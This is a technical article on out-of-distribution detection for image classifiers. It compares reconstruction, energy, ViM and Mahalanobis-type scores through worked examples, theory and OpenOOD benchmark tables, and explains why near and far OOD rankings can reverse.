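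More recent detectors tend to combine the reconstruction error with another signal. DUO, the method of Javid and colleagues, also nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how strongly an intermediate layer of the diffusion model reacts. In the example of the two sheets, a small nudge to a point in the middle can tip the denoiser towards either sheet, so the layer reacts strongly even though the copy is good. DUO sets the balance between the two signals using only ID data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it reached 88% on CIFAR-100 and 99% on SVHN, compared with 62% and 94% when Javid and colleagues ran the older method. Near images can still be difficult for DUO, which reached only 66% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

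### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

A classifier's features discard much of the pixel detail, so another option is to reconstruct the features. The simplest way is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. *ViM* applies it to the features of a trained classifier.

1. Collect the features of many training images (200,000 in the ImageNet experiments).
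2. Move the origin of the feature space so that the logits no longer need a constant for each class.
3. Find the D directions in which the training features are largest on average, measured by their squares. These span the principal subspace. D was 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the others.
4. Project the features of a new image onto this subspace. The projection is the copy, and whatever is left over is the residual.

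The reconstruction score is the length of the residual. The calculation uses no labels, so the score doesn't depend on which known class an image resembles.

For example, a network might have three features. The first two vary widely over the training images, while the third stays close to 1 or −1, with either sign equally common and unrelated to the other two. With D = 2, the principal subspace is the plane in which the third feature is zero. A typical ID image with features (6, 1, 1) has the copy (6, 1, 0) and the residual (0, 0, 1), whose length is 1. An image with features (6, 1, 4) stands out because it has the same copy but a residual of length 4.

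An image with features (60, 10, 1) also has a residual length of 1, even though its first two features are ten times as large as those of the typical image. The error measures only distance from the plane, not distance within it. Bouman and Heskes prove more generally that, for any principal subspace, some points arbitrarily far from all the training data have an error of exactly zero. The same holds for an autoencoder with only linear layers, which at its optimum uses the same subspace. Autoencoders built from ReLUs can also behave linearly beyond the edge of the training data, as ReLU classifiers do far from the origin. In small two-dimensional experiments, Bouman and Heskes found regions of near-perfect reconstruction that extended well outside the data.

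A reconstruction score can also miss images with short feature vectors, because a residual can't be longer than the vector it comes from. Halving every feature of the typical image gives (3, 0.5, 0.5) and halves the residual length to 0.5, so the image looks more familiar. The experiments on the energy score showed that unfamiliar objects often produce shorter feature vectors, but the energy score would reflect the weaker evidence.

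### Are features better than pixels?

In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared two reconstruction scores. They passed each image through EfficientNet-b4, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and took 720 feature values from five depths of the network. A diffusion model then added noise to these values and removed it to reconstruct them. One score was the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed features. The other was the negative of their cosine similarity, averaged over the five depths.

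The experiment used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and seven OOD sets of house numbers, scenes, clothing and written characters. The feature-level model averaged an AUROC of 98.8% with squared error and 99.7% with cosine similarity, while Graham's pixel-level method averaged 78.2%. On the handwritten-character set Omniglot, the pixel-level method scored only 36%, while the feature-level scores were 99% or more. Simple images are evidently much less of a problem for the feature-level model.

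Rebuilding features rather than pixels doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction score. The model labelled "AutoEncoder" in the comparison rebuilds the same 720 features and uses the same cosine similarity. Yang and colleagues made it by removing the noise-level input from their diffusion network. None of the layers they describe is narrower than the 720-number input, so the model may have no real bottleneck. It averaged 81.2%, only slightly better than pixel-level diffusion and worse than a pixel-level method based on a variational autoencoder, which averaged 90.6%. On SVHN, the AutoEncoder model reached 58%.

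The pixel models were trained only on CIFAR-10, whereas EfficientNet was also trained on over a million ImageNet photographs. Yang and colleagues attribute part of their method's advantage to this encoder, and results on two near sets suggest that it could distort the comparison. With cosine similarity, their method's AUROC was 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet but 85.6% on CIFAR-100. The encoder had already been trained on Tiny ImageNet's classes, which come from ImageNet, but differences in how the two sets were resized could also contribute to the gap.

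On CIFAR-100 the gain from using features was modest. Squared error on features reached 87.5%, compared with 86.2% for the energy score and 82.4% for pixel-level diffusion. The pixel-level figure is 20 points above the one in *DUO* for the same method, so results on this pair depend heavily on the implementation. Rebuilding features seems to help a great deal with simple far images but much less with near ones.

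### ViM: adding the residual to the energy

The residual can register changes in the features that leave the energy as it was. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, therefore adds the scaled residual length to the energy:

ViM(x) = α r(x) − log [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

Here r(x) is the residual length, f_k(x) is the logit for class k, and α is a positive constant. The second part is the energy at a temperature of 1. The name comes from treating α r(x) as the logit of an extra, imaginary class for OOD images. The softmax probability of this class ranks images in the same order as the score.

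The constant α makes the two parts comparable in size. It is the average largest logit over a sample of training images divided by their average residual length, so setting it requires no OOD images. On ID data, the imaginary logit is then as large on average as the largest real one. *ViM* also tested multiplying α by various factors, but the original value was the best choice overall.

For example, suppose the three-feature network has two classes whose logits are the first and second features. If the training images have an average largest logit of 6 and an average residual length of 1, then α = 6.

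| Features | Residual length | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 1), a typical ID image | 1 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| (6, 1, 4) | 4 | −6.0 | 18.0 |
| (3, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| (60, 10, 1) | 1 | −60.0 | −54.0 |

The second image has the same energy as the typical one, but its long residual gives it a high ViM score. The third has weaker evidence for both classes, so its energy is higher, but its residual is shorter and the two changes cancel. ViM therefore misses an image that the energy score alone would catch. This happens whenever all the features of a typical image shrink by the same factor. In the last row, the enormous logit makes the image look familiar, and the ordinary residual barely corrects this.

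The original 2022 test used ImageNet-1K as the ID data. These are the AUROC percentages for BiT, a convolutional network, and the average residual length of each OOD set.

| OOD set | Average residual length | Residual alone | Energy alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 83.9 |
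| Textures | 8.16 | 97.7 | 81.1 | 98.9 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 78.5 | 90.9 |

ViM beat both of its parts on every set. The residual worked better on sets where it was longer on average, and it was most useful on Textures. Plants from iNaturalist had the shortest residuals. *ViM* suggests that class information matters more for these species because telling them from the known classes takes fine distinctions. The gap on ImageNet-O should be read with some caution because the dataset's creators selected images that fool existing detectors. If those detectors relied on the classifier's confidence, the selection would put the energy score at a disadvantage.

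The results also depended on the network. For a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, energy averaged 94.9% and the residual 92.9%, and energy was ahead on all four sets, even Textures. ViM again beat both, at 96.2%.

OpenOOD v1.5 places three of the four sets in its far group for ImageNet and none in its near group. Even among the three far sets, neither of the two simple scores was consistently better for BiT. Energy was eight points better than the residual on iNaturalist and seventeen points worse on Textures.

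## Why would the better score change with distance?

The energy and the residual length measure different properties of an image's features. If near and far images differ from ID images in different properties, neither score has to stay ahead on both. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each score responds to only some of the ways in which features can depart from those of ID images.
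2. Near images depart mainly by giving weaker evidence for the known classes, while far images also have features outside the usual subspace.
3. The energy score can therefore be better on near sets and the residual better on far sets.

The first premise follows from the formulas for the two scores. The second is an empirical claim about photographs and trained networks. The conclusion is only that the ranking can reverse, because whether it does depends on how large the departures are compared with the ordinary variation among ID images.

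### Which departures does each score register?

At a temperature of 1, a small change Δz in the feature vector changes the energy by about

−(p₁w₁ + … + p_K w_K) · Δz

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k and w_k is its weight vector. If the network classifies an image as a dog with 99.8% probability, the sum in brackets is almost exactly the dog weights. A small change at right angles to those weights then has almost no effect on the energy. This is also true of ImageNet networks, some of which have more classes than features, so that every direction may affect at least one logit. A larger change can still lower the energy by giving another class a high logit.

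The residual length ignores any change within the principal subspace. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) proves that an image is OOD if part of its feature vector lies outside the subspace that ID features span, as long as the features vary continuously with the image. It also proves that a detector based on this test can catch OOD images only if ID features span fewer dimensions than the features of all possible images. If ID features fill the whole space, no image has a residual. ID logits, for example, fill all K dimensions because training makes a different logit large for each class.

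Real features don't lie exactly in a small subspace, so ViM needs a cut-off, and ordinary ID images have residuals too. A long residual therefore suggests that an image is OOD but doesn't prove it. The two scores also overlap somewhat, because the class weights can have components in the residual directions.

### Do near and far images depart in different ways?

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) measured the departures for one near pair. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. They divided the feature space into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much ID features vary along them within a class. In the 120 directions with the most variation, CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the class averages than ID images. In the remaining directions, both groups were about equally far from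 the averages.

Ren and colleagues also computed a distance using only the low-variation directions. The more high-variation directions they left out, the lower the AUROC. A residual also comes from low-variation directions, although *ViM* measures variation over all classes together, so the residual should have trouble with this pair, in line with the second premise.

The evidence about far images is less consistent. In the *ViM* experiments, Textures had much longer residuals than iNaturalist, though both are far sets. Findings on class evidence also conflict. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, report that near images activate the feature directions typical of their predicted class much as ID images do, while far images mostly don't. But the CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested was slightly more confident on house numbers than on CIFAR-100. The second premise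 seems to describe a tendency that some sets don't follow.

### A model with two numbers

To see how large the departures must be, suppose each image is described by two numbers. The class evidence u is high when some known class fits well, so we use −u as the score, much like the energy. The residual r is measured from its ID average, so it can be negative. Both numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The average u is 4 for ID images, 2.5 for near images and 2 for far images. The average r is 0 for ID images, 0.3 for near images and 4 for far images.

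For a random OOD image and a random ID image, the difference between the two scores is itself normal, with a mean equal to the gap between the group averages and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For near images, the gap in evidence is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which gives Φ(1.06), or about 86%.

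| OOD group | Gap in evidence | Gap in residual | AUROC of evidence | AUROC of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.5 | 0.3 | 86% | 58% |
| Far | 2 | 4 | 92% | 99.8% |

The evidence score is much better on near images, and the residual is better on far ones. This reversal disappears if the near gap in the residual grows enough while everything else stays the same. At a gap of 1, the residual reaches 76% on near images, still below the evidence score's 86%. The two scores tie at a gap of 1.5. Above that, the residual is better on both groups, and at a gap of 2 it leads by 92% to 86% on near images. There is also no reversal if the far gap in the residual is below 2, because the evidence score is then better on both groups.

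The evidence score's AUROC depends on the spread of the evidence as well as its average. Some far images get large logits by accident, so their evidence might vary more than that of ID images. If the far group's standard deviation for u were 3 instead of 1, the variance of the difference would be 1 + 9 = 10, and the score's AUROC on far images would fall to 74%. The score would then do worse on far images than on near ones, even though far images have weaker evidence on average.

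### Shouldn't far images be easier for every score?

An orange is less like the CIFAR-10 classes than a leopard is, so it should be easier for every detector to flag. In the model, both scores do improve from near to far, but the residual gains 41 points and the evidence score only 7, so the residual goes from being the worse score to being the better one.

Real detectors often agree about which sets are easy. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that several detectors gave to various OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Flipped CIFAR images and adversarially altered ones scored closer to the ID data than butterflies and handwritten digits did, and this pattern was very similar across detectors. Detectors that rank the sets in the same order can still show a reversal, where one detector does better on near sets and another does better on far sets.

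Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, because they did compare the order of the detectors. They ranked fourteen methods of estimating a model's uncertainty by how well they detected near and far images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the near and far rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On a collection of face photographs with age labels, the correlation was 0.74. Most of these methods evidently held similar positions in both rankings.

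The two rankings may agree partly because many of the methods also change the network's predictions, and a better network could help with both kinds of image. All fourteen scores also estimate the model's own uncertainty, so they may respond to similar departures. The argument predicts a reversal only between scores that respond to different departures. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared more varied scores. On convolutional networks, it found that scores based on the classifier's margins were strongest on near sets, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shift grew.

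### The best score depends on the OOD images

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives a more general reason to expect such changes. Suppose we know the density of ID images, p_ID(x), and the density of OOD images, p_OOD(x). For any permitted rate of false alarms, the detector that catches the most OOD images is the one that flags x when the likelihood ratio

p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

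is above a threshold. The idea is like spending a budget. Flagging a small region of images costs p_ID in false alarms and gains p_OOD in detections, so the best plan starts with the regions that offer the most detections per false alarm. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out that the likelihood ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC.

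The ratio contains p_OOD, so the best score can change when the OOD images change. In the two-number model, if u and r are independent, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of u and r weighted by their gaps, plus constants that don't affect the ranking. Without the constants, the logarithm is −1.5u + 0.3r for near images and −2u + 4r for far ones. Dividing each by the size of its weight on u gives −u + 0.2r and −u + 2r.

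| Score | AUROC on near | AUROC on far |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone, −u | 85.6% | 92.1% |
| Residual alone, r | 58.4% | 99.8% |
| Best for near, −u + 0.2r | 86.0% | 97.4% |
| Best for far, −u + 2r | 74.7% | 99.9% |

The best combination for far images loses eleven points on near ones, because it gives the residual ten times as much weight and the residual is mostly noise in near images. The best score changes with distance because the two gaps grow by different factors. If both gaps doubled from near to far, reaching 3 and 0.6, −u + 0.2r would be the best score for both groups.

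Many detectors use only the ID density, or a distance used in its place. This is optimal if p_OOD is the same everywhere, because the ratio of p_ID to p_OOD then depends only on p_ID. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors make this assumption without stating it. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that the ID density is optimal in a representation where OOD images are spread uniformly. A single representation may not spread both near and far images uniformly.

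Zhang and Wischik use a one-dimensional example to show how the ID density can fail. The ID data are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a detector based on density flags numbers far from zero. If the OOD numbers also have mean 0 but a standard deviation of 0.1, the detector's AUROC is 6%, because OOD numbers nearly always lie closer to zero than ID ones. If their standard deviation is 10, its AUROC is 94%. The likelihood ratio works in both cases because it flags numbers near zero in the first and far from zero in the second. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for images of house numbers, which have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 images but vary less.

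A score can be optimal for an OOD distribution that nobody had in mind. Zhang and Wischik show that using the entropy H(x) of the class probabilities as a score amounts to assuming that p_OOD(x) is proportional to p_ID(x) · exp(H(x)). By the same reasoning, the energy is optimal against ID images reweighted towards weak class evidence, and the residual against ID images reweighted towards long residuals. Roughly, the better of these two scores is the one whose reweighted images are more like the real OOD images.

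Without knowing p_OOD, there is no general way to choose a score. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a paper on searches for new particles, notes that the lemma covers only one specific alternative. When several alternatives are possible, no test is the most powerful against all of them. Training a detector on sample OOD images helps only partly. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explains that the result is optimal for the kind of OOD images used in training but may not be for others. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without some assumption about which OOD distributions matter.

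### What can a detector learn from ID images alone?

The lemma describes the best detector when both densities are known, but a real detector usually has only ID training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when that is enough. They call OOD detection learnable for a collection of ID and OOD distribution pairs if a single algorithm, given enough ID training data, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error on every pair.

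The first obstacle Fang and colleagues identify is overlap. Suppose 20% of ID images and 20% of OOD images are indistinguishable. If OOD images make up a share α of the test data, accepting the ambiguous images causes an error rate of 0.2α, and rejecting them causes one of 0.2(1 − α), so accepting them is better only when α is below a half. The ID training images contain no information about α, so no algorithm can make the right choice in every case, however many images it has. They use this kind of reasoning to prove that detection isn't learnable if the collection includes all possible distributions, unless the detector has no real choice to make.

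Detection can be unlearnable even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, as with photographs of cats and leopards, which may never be identical pixel for pixel. Fang and colleagues prove this for models of limited capacity that can accept infinitely many different inputs as ID. Their positive results require further conditions, and they conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from ID images in both class and style, which is roughly what "far" means. They also advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

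The overlap example concerns the choice of threshold, which AUROC does not require. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the theory to rankings. One result covers two OOD distributions that overlap with the ID distribution in different places. For example, suppose ID images are split equally among three types, A, B and C, while one OOD set contains only type A and another contains only type B.

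The best ranking for the first OOD set puts type A above the other types and has an AUROC of 83%. It falls short of 100% only because a third of ID images are also type A and tie with the OOD images. The best ranking for the second set puts type B on top and also reaches 83%. Ranking A first and B second gives 83% on the first set but 50% on the second, and ranking A and B equally gives 67% on both. No single ranking achieves 83% on both sets, even with unlimited ID data. Measurements are still needed to show whether class evidence suits near images and residuals suit far ones, because the theorem doesn't imply this.

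In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) define far-OOD detection as the case where every OOD input is more than a fixed distance τ from every possible ID input. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training image and reject everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training images cover more of the ID region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this separation makes detection learnable, although the number of images needed can depend on the ID distribution. If the ID region has a bounded diameter, one sample size is enough for all the ID distributions considered.

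If the ID and OOD regions are separate but can be arbitrarily close, the method fails. An OOD input could lie just beside a training image, so no fixed radius around the training images is sure to exclude it. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection isn't learnable in general under this weaker condition, even if the required sample size may vary with the distribution. Their result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Smoothness conditions on the densities can make detection learnable. The far case is thus easier in principle, but the method needs a space where distances reflect the difference between ID and OOD images, and raw pixels may not provide one.

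### Mahalanobis distance and its near-OOD problem

A detector can also miss near images when their features do contain a clear difference. The Mahalanobis distance, a common detection score, measures how far a feature vector is from the average of its nearest class, in units of the usual variation. For class k,

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

where z is the feature vector, μ_k is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix within classes, which all classes share. The score is the smallest MD_k. Along the perpendicular directions that Ren and colleagues used, the formula becomes a sum:

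MD_k(z) = d₁²/λ₁ + … + d_D²/λ_D

Here d_j is the displacement from the class average in direction j, and λ_j is the variance in that direction. For an ID image of class k, each direction adds about 1 on average, whether or not it helps separate ID from OOD images.

Ren and colleagues argued that the directions that don't separate ID from OOD data can outweigh the ones that do. They simulated two classes with 1,024 features. The class averages were −1 and 1 in the first feature and 0 in all the others, and every feature had a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD groups had averages of −3 and 3 in the first feature and were distributed identically to the ID data in the rest.

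An OOD point is therefore 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class average, which adds 8² = 64 to its score. This difference would be unmistakable if the score used only the first feature. But random variation in all the features adds up, so the scores of ID points average about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. With a normal approximation, a gap of 64 gives an AUROC of about 83%, and the simulation gave 83.13%.

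Their solution, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z)

The background distance, MD₀, is the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. In the 1,023 features that don't depend on class, it almost equals the class distance, so the two cancel when subtracted. In the first feature, the background distribution is much wider because it covers both classes. For a typical OOD point, this feature adds about 65 to the class distance but only about 8.5 to the background distance, a difference of about 56. For ID points, the difference averages about 0. The AUROC rises to 100%.

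The improvement on real images was smaller. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 75%, the relative version 81% and the softmax baseline 80%. Using only the 76 directions with the most variation gave almost 80%, which supports the idea that the other directions mostly add noise. The background distance alone scored only 53%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the useful directions represent differences between classes and that the others represent features common to all images.

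The subtraction also changes the implied OOD distribution. Plain Mahalanobis distance treats OOD images as uniformly spread, whereas the relative distance treats them as distributed like the training data as a whole. That assumption is sensible for near images, which share many ordinary features with the training data, but it could be a poor one for far images. If a simulated point were fifty standard deviations from normal in one of the shared features, the class and background distances would both rise by 2,500, so the relative distance would barely change.

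Recent results don't consistently show this drawback. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Shin and Kim report that the relative version raised the near AUROC from 55% to 77% and the far AUROC from 74% to 86%. On a vision transformer, it raised the near AUROC by one point and barely changed the far AUROC. The ResNet-50 result suggests that irrelevant variation can make far images harder to detect too. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found plain Mahalanobis distance weak on near sets and improved it by adjusting the covariance matrix, so subtracting a background isn't the only remedy.

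How much the subtraction helps also depends on training. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, again with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Before the model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 67% and the relative distance 80%. After fine-tuning, the plain distance was slightly ahead, at 94% against 93%. They suggest that fine-tuning had made most of the features useful for telling classes apart, which would leave little irrelevant variation to subtract.

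## Do image benchmarks show the ranking reversing?

In three of the four main tests in OpenOOD v1.5, energy beats ViM on near images and loses to it on far ones. But ViM's lead on far images depends heavily on a single set of pattern images, and some other scores do well on both groups.

Zhang and colleagues used four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K tested on the same OOD sets. For ImageNet-200 and the two CIFAR datasets, they trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, three times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC. For ImageNet-1K they used one public ResNet-50, so those results have no standard deviation. The group averages weight NINCO and SSB-hard equally, although SSB-hard has about eight times as many images.

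Many detectors have a setting to choose, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour search. Zhang and colleagues chose the value with the best AUROC on separate validation images, whose OOD classes don't appear in the test sets. For the CIFAR tests, the OOD validation images came from Tiny ImageNet, which is also the source of a near test set. For the ImageNet tests, they came from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of a far test set. Tuning could therefore in principle favour near images on CIFAR and far images on ImageNet.

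*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) suggests that tuning a single constant on validation data does little to inflate results. Lee and Kang used OpenOOD's validation set to choose the constant that balances two parts of a Mahalanobis-type score, and this didn't inflate the results, but more flexible fitting did. A linear score fitted to all the features, using sample images from the OOD set it would face, reached an average AUROC of 98.9% on ImageNet and 94.5% on CIFAR-100. When they withheld that whole set from the fitting, the averages dropped to 91.7% and 74.7%, because the score had learned to recognise particular datasets rather than unfamiliar images in general.

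### Energy against ViM

The 2023 results are AUROC percentages, with the standard deviation over training runs where there is one.

| ID data | Energy, near | ViM, near | Energy, far | ViM, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 88.68 ± 0.28 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 93.48 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 74.98 ± 0.13 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | 81.70 ± 0.62 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 78.68 ± 0.24 | 90.86 ± 0.21 | 91.26 ± 0.19 |
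| ImageNet-1K | 75.89 | 72.08 | 89.47 | 92.68 |

ViM does better than energy on far images in every benchmark, and energy does better on near images in every benchmark except CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, ViM leads on both groups, but its lead is larger on far images (2.3 points) than on near ones (1.1 points), as expected.

Energy's leads on near images, 5.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on ImageNet-200, are reliable because each is at least fifteen times the larger of the two standard deviations. ViM's leads on far images are less certain. Its 1.9-point lead on CIFAR-100 is about three times the larger standard deviation, but its 0.4-point lead on ImageNet-200 is only about twice as large, and three training runs are too few to make much of that. On ImageNet-1K, both gaps exceed three points, which is large compared with the standard deviations on the other datasets, but only one network was tested,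 so we can't tell how much another ResNet-50 would differ.

The result also depends on the metric. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists FPR95 for the same detectors, which is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when 95% of OOD images are caught. With FPR95, the order reverses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K but not on ImageNet-200, where ViM is slightly better even on near images (59% against 60%). On ImageNet-200's far images, ViM's advantage is much clearer than in AUROC (27% against 35%). FPR95 depends on the OOD images that look most familiar to the detector, and ViM seems to leave fewer of those in the far sets.

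ViM is the energy score plus a scaled residual, so the table shows the effect of adding that residual. Wang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, if no scores tie, the resulting change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs whose order the new score corrects minus the share it newly misorders. On CIFAR-100, the residual therefore newly misorders about six more near pairs per hundred than it corrects, while on the far group it corrects about two more per hundred than it newly misorders.

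This is good evidence that the residual is mostly noise on those near images, as assumed in the two-number model. The benchmark doesn't test the residual alone, so it can't show whether a pure reconstruction score would beat energy on the far sets.

### One set of textures does much of the work

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUROC for each OOD set separately. The next table shows ViM's AUROC minus energy's, so a positive number means ViM is better.

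| ID data | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 +1.4, Tiny ImageNet +0.8 | MNIST +0.4, SVHN +2.7, Textures +5.7, Places365 +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 −6.8, Tiny ImageNet −5.0 | MNIST +2.7, SVHN +1.1, Textures +7.6, Places365 −3.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard −5.8, NINCO −1.9 | iNaturalist −1.6, Textures +3.8, OpenImage-O −1.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard −6.5, NINCO −1.1 | iNaturalist −1.1, Textures +9.3, OpenImage-O +1.4 |

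ViM has its largest lead on Textures in all four rows. Without that set, the far averages on CIFAR-100 would be nearly equal, at 80.2% for energy and 80.3% for ViM. On ImageNet-200 energy would lead by 1.3 points, and on ImageNet-1K ViM's lead would shrink from 3.2 points to 0.2. Energy's advantage on near images is more dependable, since it beats ViM on every near set outside the CIFAR-10 test.

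The ImageNet-1K reversal comes mostly from the difference between SSB-hard and Textures. Energy leads by the same 1.1 points on NINCO, which counts as near, and iNaturalist, which counts as far. Plants photographed in the wild probably don't push a network's features far outside the usual subspace, whereas a close-up of stripes or bubbles might. The original ViM experiments fit this explanation, because the residuals were longest on Textures and shortest on iNaturalist.

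Places365 is a far set that behaves like a near one for the CIFAR-100 network. CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and sea, so photographs of scenes may produce features that were common in training. ViM has a tiny lead on the same set when the network is trained only on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-100 also shows that far images aren't always easier. Energy does slightly worse on the far group than on the near one there, and softmax probability drops from 80.3% to 77.8%. A measurement by Park and colleagues helps to explain this. They computed how sharply the energy curves as the features change, which works out as

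p₁‖w₁‖² + … + p_K‖w_K‖² − ‖p₁w₁ + … + p_Kw_K‖²

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k and w_k is its weight vector. The result is close to zero if one class has nearly all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over classes with different weights. On the other three ID datasets, the average rises from ID to near to far images. On CIFAR-100 it is 2.6 times the ID value for near images but only 2.3 times for far ones. The far images leave this network slightly less torn between classes than the near ones do, which a score based on class evidence can't turn to its advantage.

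### Other pairs of scores

Zhang and colleagues also tested several other scores on the same networks, which helps show whether the reversal is specific to ViM. The nearest-neighbour score ignores the logits. It scales every feature vector to the same length and measures the distance from a test image to its k-th nearest training image. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, while ASH removes small ones and rescales the rest. Both then compute the energy from the altered features. Each cell gives the near AUROC followed by the far one.

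| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
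| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

The ranking also reverses on the same three datasets when softmax probability, rather than energy, is compared with ViM. On ImageNet-200, the gap on far images grows from 0.4 to 1.1 points, well outside the spread between runs, so the reversal there looks better supported with softmax than with energy.

The nearest-neighbour score is a better test than ViM because it doesn't contain the energy. It also trails energy on near images and beats it on far ones for CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-200 it beats energy on all three far sets, and on CIFAR-100 it still leads by 1.7 points without Textures. On ImageNet-1K its small far advantage comes entirely from Textures, where it scores 97.1% against energy's 88.7%, while energy is ahead on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. The evidence that energy does worse on far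 images therefore extends beyond ViM and Textures, but there is less of it on ImageNet-1K, the largest benchmark.

The results for Mahalanobis distance weaken the pattern. Energy beats it on both near and far images in all four tests, though the gap is always smaller on far images. On the ImageNet-1K far sets the gap is still 15 points, so measuring distances between features doesn't by itself make a detector good at far images.

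With the relative version, the ranking reverses in the opposite direction. On ImageNet-1K it beats energy by 1.1 points on near images and loses by 3.1 on far ones, which fits its assumption that OOD images share the ordinary features of the training data. On CIFAR-100, however, it loses to energy by 0.8 points on near images and wins by 3.2 on far ones.

None of these comparisons covers pixel reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues left out generative detectors, saying that such methods hadn't yet worked at ImageNet scale and were generally less competitive. The published diffusion and autoencoder results come from other test sets and training procedures, so they can't be added to this table.

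### Near and far results often improve together

In the ImageNet-1K results by Zhang and colleagues, near AUROC rises with far AUROC across methods, though more slowly. If methods that do better on far images usually do better on near images too, a reversal between two particular scores might be a minor exception.

ASH is the best example. With the ResNet-50, it leads on both near and far images among all the post-hoc methods that Zhang and colleagues list. ReAct comes second on both, beating ViM by 5.3 points on near images and 1.0 on far ones. ReAct cuts off extreme feature values, which removes some of the large logits that unusual images get by accident. Most of its gain over plain energy is on far images (4.2 points, against 1.5 on near ones), so part of energy's weakness on far images seems to be fixable without measuring a residual.

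The advantage doesn't carry over to small images. On CIFAR-10, ASH is about twelve points below softmax probability on both groups. Results also differ greatly for transformers, another type of network.

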